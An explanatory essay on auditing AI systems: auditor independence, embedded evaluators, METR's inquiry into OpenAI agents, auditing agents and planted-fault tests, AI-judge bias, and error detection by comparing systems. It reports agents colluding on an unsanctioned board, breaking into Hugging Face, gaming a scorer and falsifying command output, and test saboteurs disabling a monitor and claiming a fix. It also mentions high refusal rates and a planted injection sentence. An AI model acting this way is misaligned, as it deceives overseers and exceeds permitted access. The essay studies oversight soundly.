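When a company hires its own auditor, as under the White House accord, the auditor may want the contract again next year. The company can also look for an auditor who is likely to be lenient. If five audit firms each have a one-in-five chance of approving a badly controlled system, and their judgements are independent, a company that consults all five before signing a contract has a 67% chance of finding at least one that would approve it. The public then sees one favourable report and doesn't learn that the company consulted four other firms.

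To prevent such shopping, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. They want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. One possibility would be a levy on developers that a public body spends on auditors of its own choosing, so that companies would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. Some of the paper's contributors work for UL Solutions, a product-testing business, or the AI Underwriting Company, which is behind a certification scheme for AI agents. Both firms could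 gain from wider auditing.

A narrower conflict arises when an auditor examines its own earlier work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about firms that help design a developer's safety controls and then assess them. She also points out that customers may mistake a favourable report of narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Her example of firms assessing their own work is still a good one, because accountancy restricts auditors from doing this for the same reason.

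An inspector that refuses payment can still depend on the companies it inspects. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept access to models and free use of them, and could do much less without either. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR needs good working relationships with companies, so it let participants leave the exercise quietly and contested relatively few redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but by its own account the pressure affected the doubtful cases, where readers most need the inspector to be candid.

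### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier developer to give a team of third-party evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, which is far more than auditors usually get (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei wanted the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities and saw embedded evaluators as the key to verifying that companies were doing so. He cited banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic immediately committed to providing this access, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

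Chiodo called the proposal "extremely naive" in an interview with Krywko. He argued that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than an auditor with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. But he also feared that evaluators with a badge and a desk would go to Friday drinks, make friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

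They also objected to the publication terms. Anthropic would be able to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought that reserving a right to redact in a first proposal already gave up the contest over safety. Edwards expected redaction to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

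Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the access as permanent, but at that stage it depended entirely on Anthropic's promise, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down.

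Anthropic later addressed some of this. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's access had begun, and that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. It added that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

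That largely meets Chiodo's demand for access to people. It doesn't reduce capture and may make it worse, because the conversations that inform evaluators can also lead to friendships. Moving evaluators to a different company every year or two would help, but it would remove people who have just learned how the company works.

Only a law could make the access irrevocable. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on frontier AI. If a legislature adopted the idea and gave the evaluators a statutory right to stay, they would be much more like bank supervisors.

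### Competence

An inspector without the right expertise can read every file and still accept a reassuring answer that a specialist would have questioned. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because it cannot properly audit a role it lacks. By that standard, six people cannot audit a large AI company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations subcontract specialists or form consortia to get the expertise they lack. Desai argues that neither engineers who understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, nor assurance professionals who know how to test a company's controls, are qualified by their background to assess everything.

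Skilled inspectors also do better work when they have settled methods to apply. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. (Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.) In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that such tests exist yet for the risk that humans lose control of AI. Companies do not usually make structured safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute. A good score on a test of a model's conduct may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concludes that the science is not yet advanced enough to support the current discussion of auditing.

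Her doubt applies much less to everyday errors. A pharmacist with a recording can settle whether a clinical note names the drug that the doctor prescribed. For inspecting an AI scribe, the scarce expertise is more likely to be clinical.

### Freedom to publish

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's autumn 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. But the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

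The new terms are better for the evaluator. Сизов reports that Anthropic has no veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it removed the details because they were confidential and might help rival developers move faster.

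Better access may lead to more redactions, because an evaluator who sees more secrets has more that the company wants to remove. Edwards's prediction also looks fairly good, because Anthropic's reason concerns its competitors. However, a company that wants AI development to slow down could give the same reason in good faith. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing but have to trust METR's judgement of them. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a redacted version while the board and, in some cases, regulators received the full report. A regulator with both versions could check whether the company had redacted secrets or information that was only embarrassing.

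### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then allowed an outside inquiry, which produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after the first data turned out to be inadequate.

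OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which shares the report's title, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI did not pay for the assessment. It did cover the cost of using its models to analyse the material, which METR put at about $400,000 at normal prices. OpenAI could redact information, but METR wrote that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

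The investigators established that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in the agents' reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators rarely found agents that seemed motivated to deceive humans.

They also found that agents had deliberately falsified the displayed results of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications were trial runs that a reader could easily spot, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the original records. Even so, an agent may be able to tamper with the log that an inspector relies on, so inspectors need records that the system cannot access.

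OpenAI's agreement with METR limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and almost all the data covered 7 to 13 July. Agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The inquiry also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the planned remedies. METR's findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but they provide no evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

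The investigators also could not query the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not change one condition at a time to see which one triggered the behaviour.

Because they had so much material and so little time, the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. Commenters on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quote a footnote about one consequence. A model analysing the transcripts described an act without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second model check the account, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. METR found no specific evidence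 that either model had done this intentionally.

Commenters disagreed about how much the inquiry was worth. One objected to the small team and narrow scope. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted inspectors to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, by law if necessary. A third thought the report was limited but much better than having only the company's version. The third view seems fair, particularly because OpenAI published its own report, which METR did not see in advance and was not tasked with checking.

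## Can an AI system be the inspector?

Language models did much of the reading in METR's inquiry at OpenAI. An AI system can play three roles in an inspection. An AI judge grades single outputs, such as one clinical note. An auditing agent plans and runs a whole examination, choosing its own questions as it goes. A confidential reader reads material that a company won't show outsiders and passes on only a conclusion.

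AI judges and auditing agents already do useful work at a scale that people can't match. They also overlook faults and raise false alarms, and many judges treat their own outputs differently from other models' outputs. For now, a person needs to check the findings. The confidential reader is still mostly a proposal.

### How an auditing agent works

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free auditing agent that anyone can run on a language model. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a health chatbot drops a correct warning when a patient argues with it. An examination with Petri would go roughly like this:

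1. The inspector writes a short instruction, called a seed, that describes the behaviour to look for.
2. An "auditor" model turns the seed into a scenario. It invents a patient, a complaint and, if the chatbot can use other software, the results that this software returns.
3. The auditor model talks to the chatbot over many turns and adapts to its answers. The invented patient might first ask politely, then claim that a doctor has already approved stopping the drug.
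4. A separate "judge" model reads the transcript, summarises it and scores it for particular kinds of bad behaviour.
5. Petri combines the results of many such conversations, and the inspector reads the summary and the most worrying transcripts.

The inspector can test each new idea with only minutes of hands-on work. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders can use the tool too. According to its release post, *Petri*, the UK's AI Security Institute used a pre-release version of it to test Sonnet 4.5. But most published figures on how well auditing agents work come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, usually without the product built around them.

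A scenario invented by a model can look artificial, and the target may recognise it as a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and several measures to make the tests more realistic. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that version 3.0 followed in May with another component for realism, and that Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, at the same time. The handover makes the software more independent of Anthropic, but an inspector still has to choose which developer's models will act as auditor and judge, and shouldn't default to those of the company under inspection.

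A later paper, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026), takes records of real programming sessions and has the auditor continue them from some point. This leaves the auditor much less to invent, and the method needs no private customer data. But results varied between runs of the same audit, and the paper covered only a limited selection of models.

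*ANCHOR* (2026) addresses a different weakness. Its auditor plays a malicious user who wants help with something catastrophic. Existing auditor models either refuse to play this part or play it badly, so the target looks safer than it is.

### How often agents find planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model, so researchers plant faults in test models and count how many an auditor finds. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that Anthropic built in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an agent with 13 sets of tools. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test that combined an agent with a human auditor.

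| What the researchers planted | Result for the agent | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden goal (2025) | 13% of single runs; 42% after pooling many runs | 3 of 4 human teams |
| Ten behaviours (2025) | No result without human review | 7 of 10, with a person reviewing the agent's transcripts |
| 14 behaviours across 56 models (2026) | 35.5% of runs using chat only; 58.0% with the best extra tool | No comparison |
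| Sabotage in 3 of 5 models (2026) | 1 of 3 saboteurs | 3 of 3, by a person working with the agent |

The model's hidden goal was to do whatever it believed its training software would score highly. Anthropic had first set this puzzle for four teams of human researchers, and the only team that failed had neither the model's weights nor its training data. The agent relied heavily on tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching the training data. Its single runs often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis.

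Pooling runs helps with that, up to a point. If each run has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, ten runs will include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time. But a person or program still has to recognise which answer is correct.

The 2025 figures may also overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers used the hidden-goal puzzle both to develop the agent and to test it. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* noticed that the agents missed two of the more dangerous planted behaviours. One was deliberately poor research. The other was writing code that passes specific tests without doing the job properly, a fault that a software buyer would most want an inspector to catch.

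AuditBench shows more clearly which faults are hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model to show one behaviour and to deny it under questioning. Their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated for a fixed time and then submitted up to ten guesses. They repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools. Using only chat, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Flattery and self-promotion were also easy to find, because they appeared in ordinary replies.

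Behaviours that needed a trigger were much harder to find. One model gave only enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everybody else, so an agent that never claimed to work at Anthropic saw nothing unusual. The tool that solved this case made the target model write messages as if it were the user. Some of these began by saying the writer was an Anthropic researcher, and when the agent sent them back, the target became effusive. An inspector would face much the same problem with an AI scribe that gets only one drug name wrong or fails only with one regional accent.

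The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second model to generate many varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internals helped mainly with the easier targets, and one that was supposed to make the target more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%. This counts against the argument by Casper and colleagues that a rigorous audit needs white-box access, but doesn't refute it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools produced correct evidence that the agent then failed to use. The agent might call a good tool five or ten times and then go back to ordinary conversation. A skilled person or a better model might have done more with the same evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model when it appeared in 2025, and current agents would probably beat these figures.

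### Lost evidence and false alarms

The sabotage test shows that an agent can find a fault and still fail to report it. Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to damage Anthropic's work and left two others benign. When one of the sabotaging models had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it made the detection functions return empty results and said the problem was fixed. The auditing agent used about 700 seeds to run about 2,100 conversations with the models, and wrote a report on each model.

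For two of the saboteurs, the report didn't mention sabotage and the average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models. The judge had nearly always flagged the evidence in the transcripts, but it was lost when the agent summarised everything. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 2, the sabotage raises the overall average by less than 0.1. Sam Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, read the highest-scoring transcripts himself and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

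That is strong evidence for having a person read the worst cases, but the test was fairly easy. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was sabotage. The agent would also have succeeded on its own if the saboteurs had been compared with the ordinary released model, which misbehaved much less than the benign test versions.

False alarms are harder to quantify. Bowman put the chance of being a saboteur below 50% for both benign models, so he wrongly accused neither. He did find some worrying behaviour in them, including a clearly false report from one that was acting as a monitor, which was a real fault but not the sabotage he was looking for. AuditBench doesn't penalise false findings. A run counts as a success if any of its guesses is right, and since each model has only one planted behaviour, a successful run could include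 nine wrong guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues do report that some tools produced signs of misconduct where there was none, and that the agent wasted time on these false signs.

In routine inspection, false alarms could easily outnumber real findings. Suppose an AI judge checks 10,000 clinical notes, of which 50 name the wrong drug. It catches 90% of the bad notes and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. The clinic receives 45 real errors and 199 false alarms, so only 18% of the flags are right. Checking these 244 flags is still far less work than reading every note, provided that each flag comes with something a pharmacist can check quickly, such as the sentence in the note and the matching moment in the recording. With only a score, the pharmacist would have to check the whole note against the recording.

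### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Competitors have expertise that few other outsiders can match. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, partly with forerunners of Petri.

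OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, where no model could look anything up. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented more. The Claude models were good at keeping hidden instructions secret but weaker against users who rephrased a harmful request as a question about the past. Testing OpenAI's models, Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, such as requests for detailed drug-making instructions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

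OpenAI doesn't seem to have been very surprised by Anthropic's findings. It wrote that they generally matched problems it was already working on, and that its own tests had also shown o3 to be robust. But it credited Anthropic with testing some unusual scenarios, including whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". The public probably gained more than OpenAI did, because a rival had now described these weaknesses publicly.

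The exercise also differed from an inspection of deployed systems. Both companies relaxed some of the normal safeguards on their models, so a customer can't tell from the results what the finished product would have let through. OpenAI had developed some of its test conversations by looking for weaknesses in its own models and then replayed them to Claude, so those conversations may have missed other weaknesses in Claude.

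In one set of attacks, the automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of the apparent gap came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord wanted a presentable way to turn away families and disabled people. Claude Opus 4 answered with lawful criteria, such as rental history, and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. The grader marked this as a failure, although it accepted a blunter refusal from Claude Sonnet 4. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two from Anthropic. If OpenAI had published the scores without reading the transcripts, it would have reported a weakness in a competitor's models that was largely due to grading errors.

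Anthropic expected joint tests like this to remain a small part of its work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. They would be a weak foundation for regular inspection in any case, because both companies can stop taking part whenever they want, and both know that they are about to publish findings on each other's models.

### Do AI judges favour their own work?

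OpenAI attributed its grader's errors to subtle answers, and nothing in its account shows that the grader preferred OpenAI's models. Other researchers have measured such preferences directly. The main difficulty in measuring them is that a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing answers of nearly equal quality. Two models that were not among the 20 under test scored every answer, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Each judge saw its own answer beside another model's, in both orders. The researchers then calculated:

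bias = (share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times) − (share in which it picks a pre-selected answer both times when neither answer is its own)

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, for a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%, for a bias of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. The term "self-preference" is therefore misleading for some of these judges, though marking down its own answers does not make a judge more accurate. The method relies on two AI models to decide which answers are equally good, and their verdicts matched those of human experts in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

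Clear criteria don't remove the problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 AI judges decide whether pieces of code would pass specific tests, which could be run to establish the right answer. Eight judges were significantly more likely to pass their own failing code than failing code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias. Some of the difference may arise because a model that misunderstood a task when writing the code may misunderstand it again when grading.

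Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, which could easily change their ranking. The effect was stronger for criteria on communication and emergency referrals than for those on accuracy. HealthBench had no computer-checked answers, so they used a majority vote of five AI judges as the reference.

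The bias extends to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examined four older families of open models in 9,312 judgements, with no model judging its own text. A model's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Familiarity may explain much of this, because the judges found text from their own family easier to predict. The order of the answers mattered even more. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges named a different winner in 55.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

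Some of these problems have simple remedies. An inspector can present each pair in both orders and choose a judge from a different developer. Hiding the names also helps, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels identifying an output's source can bias a judge in either direction. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by making judges compare answers on five separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and then take a majority vote. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a panel of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

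A panel of AI judges doesn't help when all its members share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behavior tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. This should concern inspectors in particular, because a panel of AI judges might confirm that a chatbot is as careful as it claims to be, and their agreement would look like independent evidence.

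The case for AI judges is still strong, mainly because they cost less than human graders. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human graders would have cost between $5,000 and $7,500. An inspector could spend part of the savings on having experts grade a random sample as well as the flagged cases. The random sample would show how often the AI judge is wrong on the system being inspected, which no general benchmark can establish.

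### Reading what the inspector may not see

Confidentiality is the most distinctive argument for an AI inspector. A company may refuse to show an auditor its customers' conversations, or training details that a rival could copy. Brundage and colleagues propose AI summaries of such material, which would rely on newly developed techniques.

In a simple version, an inspector wants to know how many customers have complained that an AI scribe recorded the wrong drug. The inspector and the vendor agree on a model and an exact question. The model runs on the vendor's own computers, reads the complaints and outputs only a number, so patients' details stay with the vendor. There is also no risk of the model later taking confidential information to a competitor, as a human auditor could after changing jobs.

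The inspector then has to trust a number without seeing the evidence behind it. The vendor might leave out some files or run a different model from the agreed one, and a sentence hidden in a document could instruct the model to ignore complaints. The model could also miscount. The inspector could check by having a few cooperating clinics send in complaints through the normal channel beforehand, with details that only the inspector knows. If the model can't confirm that those complaints are in the files, something has gone wrong, but the inspector won't yet know whether the vendor or the model caused it.

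This arrangement suits questions with short, factual answers. It would be much less suitable for judging whether a company's safety precautions are adequate. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, the public at least had METR's word on what the evidence showed. With a confidential reader, no independent person would have seen the evidence.

### Who signs the finding?

Laws and standards that define an auditor generally describe people or organisations. A notified body under the EU's AI Act must have legal personality, which an AI system lacks. New York City's rules on hiring tools define an independent auditor as "a person or group" capable of impartial judgement. EU law on company accounts requires a human auditor to sign the audit report, even when a firm does the audit. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, requires at least one person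 to make the certification decision. An AI system could not sign under any of these rules, although they leave auditors considerable freedom to use AI to collect and analyse evidence.

The Illinois audits could begin without any agreed limit on how much of the work an AI system may do. A firm could sign a report that an AI agent had researched and written almost entirely. That would satisfy a signature requirement but provide little of the human checking that determined the outcome of the sabotage test.

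A signature on an inspection report is useful because the signer has something to lose. An audit firm can lose its accreditation, and a court can question its staff about why they ignored a warning. If the inspector were an AI model, withdrawing it from use would punish nobody, and the firm using it could replace it the same day.

If the firm is responsible for the agent's mistakes, it needs to know how often the agent makes them. It could plant known errors in a copy of the system under inspection and report how many the agent found and how many of its other findings were false. It would also have to keep the transcripts and record which version of the model it used, because auditing agents can reach different results on different runs, and a company that disputes a finding may not be able to reproduce it.

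## How can comparing two systems expose an error without an answer key?

Suppose two AI scribes write notes on the same consultation, in which the doctor prescribes a single drug. One note records metformin, for diabetes, and the other metoprolol, for high blood pressure. An inspector can know that at least one note is wrong without a recording or medical training. The inspector can't tell from the notes which one is wrong, and both may be, because the doctor may have prescribed something else. If both notes record metformin, the inspector learns much less, since both scribes may have misheard the drug's name in the same way.

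Two systems that disagree cannot both be entirely correct, but two that agree completely could have any score from perfect to zero. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this asymmetry to build alarms in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*. On yes-or-no questions, exactly one of the two systems is wrong each time they disagree. If they disagree on 140 of 1,000 cases, one of them must have made at least 70 errors. An inspector who requires every system to be right 95% of the time allows at most 50 errors, and can therefore raise the alarm before an expert has looked at any of the cases.

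Such alarms can badly understate a problem. Corrada-Emmanuel tried one on 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, graded by GPT-4 and by the benchmark's creators. GPT-4 declared 3 ties and the creators declared 10. These totals alone implied that at least one grader was right less than about 46% of the time on one kind of verdict. Against a reference based on human experts' judgements, GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties.

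### A worked example

Suppose systems A and B each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and A is wrong on 100 and B on 50. If their errors are independent, A's 10% error rate also holds for the 50 cases B gets wrong, so both are wrong on 5 cases.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| A wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The inspector doesn't have this table and knows only that the systems agree on 860 cases and disagree on 140. An expert who reviews the 140 disagreements will find 95 of A's 100 errors and 45 of B's 50. In 140 cases drawn at random, the expert would find about 14 of A's errors and 7 of B's. Reviewing the disagreements misses the 5 shared errors, which are among the 860 agreements.

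Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of the more accurate system's errors that disagreement exposes:

share exposed = 1 − (rate at which both are wrong) ÷ (error rate of the more accurate system)

Here that is 1 − 0.5% ÷ 5%, or 90%, which equals A's accuracy because the errors are independent. The comparison exposes B's mistakes whenever A is right, so a mediocre system can be a useful check on a better one. If A were wrong on 200 cases instead of 100, the comparison would still expose 40 of B's 50 errors, but the expert would have to review 230 disagreements. The share falls if the two systems tend to fail on the same cases, and reaches zero if A makes every mistake that B makes.

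When two systems both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same answer, so comparing them cannot expose the error. Open answers such as drug names make comparison a little more useful, because two systems can both be wrong and still differ. However, correct answers can also differ in wording. "Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are the same drug, so the inspector needs rules for what counts as the same answer.

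### Adding a third system

Suppose system C is also wrong on 100 cases, independently of A and B. The inspector could use C to settle the 140 disagreements. C would agree with the correct system in 126 of them and with the wrong one in 14. With the 5 errors that A and B share, the majority would be wrong on 19 cases, compared with 50 for B, the best single system.

The inspector could instead send an expert every case on which the three systems do not all agree. About 0.5 errors per 1,000 cases would go undetected, down from 5 with A and B alone. The expert would review 230 cases per 1,000, 90 more than before, and 85 or 86 of those 90 would be C's own mistakes. Finding four or five more errors this way takes a lot of extra work, but it may be worth it for insulin doses.

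A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best system. If one system is wrong on 10 cases in 1,000 and two others are wrong on 150 each, again independently, the majority is wrong on about 25. The inspector would make fewer errors by trusting the best system alone, but without reference answers may not know which one it is.

A majority vote is also misleading when the systems voting are related. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data and their prompt templates. A method that treats all three as independent counts agreement between the related pair as two pieces of evidence, and reaches the opposite verdict from a method that accounts for the relationship. If C were A under another brand name, the majority vote would reproduce A's 100 errors.

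Experiments with language models moderately support voting. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a majority vote of eleven models ranked fourth on one dataset, ahead of seven of the individual models. That is useful to an inspector who doesn't know in advance which model is best.

Votes may be even better at ranking systems. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models, each in two modes, on the direction of symbols on eye charts. How often each agreed with the consensus correlated almost perfectly with its true accuracy (0.998). One model agreed with the consensus 97.2% of the time and was correct 97.0% of the time, while another scored 44.2% and 43.0%. But the models shared a tendency to answer "right", which made the consensus look more reliable than it was on a chart where every symbol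 did point right. On a chart where every symbol pointed left, the same bias could have produced a confident wrong answer.

### Deciding who is right

A vote may be enough to sort products into better and worse, but correcting a patient's record requires someone to adjudicate. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, shows how much work this can take. Three people independently read a sample of 651 descriptions of grants to American universities and decided, under one set of written rules, whether each named research as the purpose. They made 1,953 individual readings, then met to settle the 152 descriptions on which they had split.

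With the extra readers and adjudicated answers, the estimated total of research grants was $13.49 billion, $2.20 billion more than with the first reader's answers alone. A hospital takes a similar risk when it asks one specialist to settle every discrepancy. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical tests, warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because any mistakes the clinician made would distort the estimated error rates of everyone else.

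There may also be too many discrepancies to review. Koomullil's three language models gave different labels to 20% of the 121,070 distinct descriptions, or about 24,000. Koomullil therefore tried a rule that favoured descriptions that covered a lot of money and were likely to have the wrong predicted label. When 100 descriptions were chosen this way for review, the typical error in the estimated total was 42% smaller than when they were chosen by money alone. The comparison counted only the number of reference answers each rule used, not the labour of producing them. A clinic could use possible harm in place of money, and so review a disagreement about a dose of warfarin before one about the date of a flu jab.

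In the example with A and B, if an expert spends five minutes on each case, reviewing the 140 discrepancies takes just under 12 hours, while reviewing all 1,000 cases takes 83. Having a second expert review the same cases doubles the total hours. The adjudicator should not know which system gave which answer, and should be able to decide that both are wrong or both are acceptable.

Reviewing only discrepancies makes both systems look better than they are. B's error rate would appear to be 4.5% when it is 5%, and A's 9.5% when it is 10%. A random sample of the agreements can help correct this, but it has to be large. If the expert also reviewed 100 of the 860 agreements, the chance of finding at least one of the 5 shared errors would be about 46%.

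### Origins in software testing

Programmers had to deal with errors without an answer key long before AI inspectors did. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Algirdas Avižienis proposed *N*-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output, so that the system can keep working despite its faults.

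Differential testing finds faults by giving several systems the same input and comparing their outputs. William McKeeman developed it at the computer maker Digital to test compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run. Software testers call a way to know the correct output an oracle, and Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe the lack of one as a bottleneck in automating tests. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, worked without an oracle by feeding the same randomly generated program to several compilers and comparing the results. If one result differed, it indicated a possible bug.

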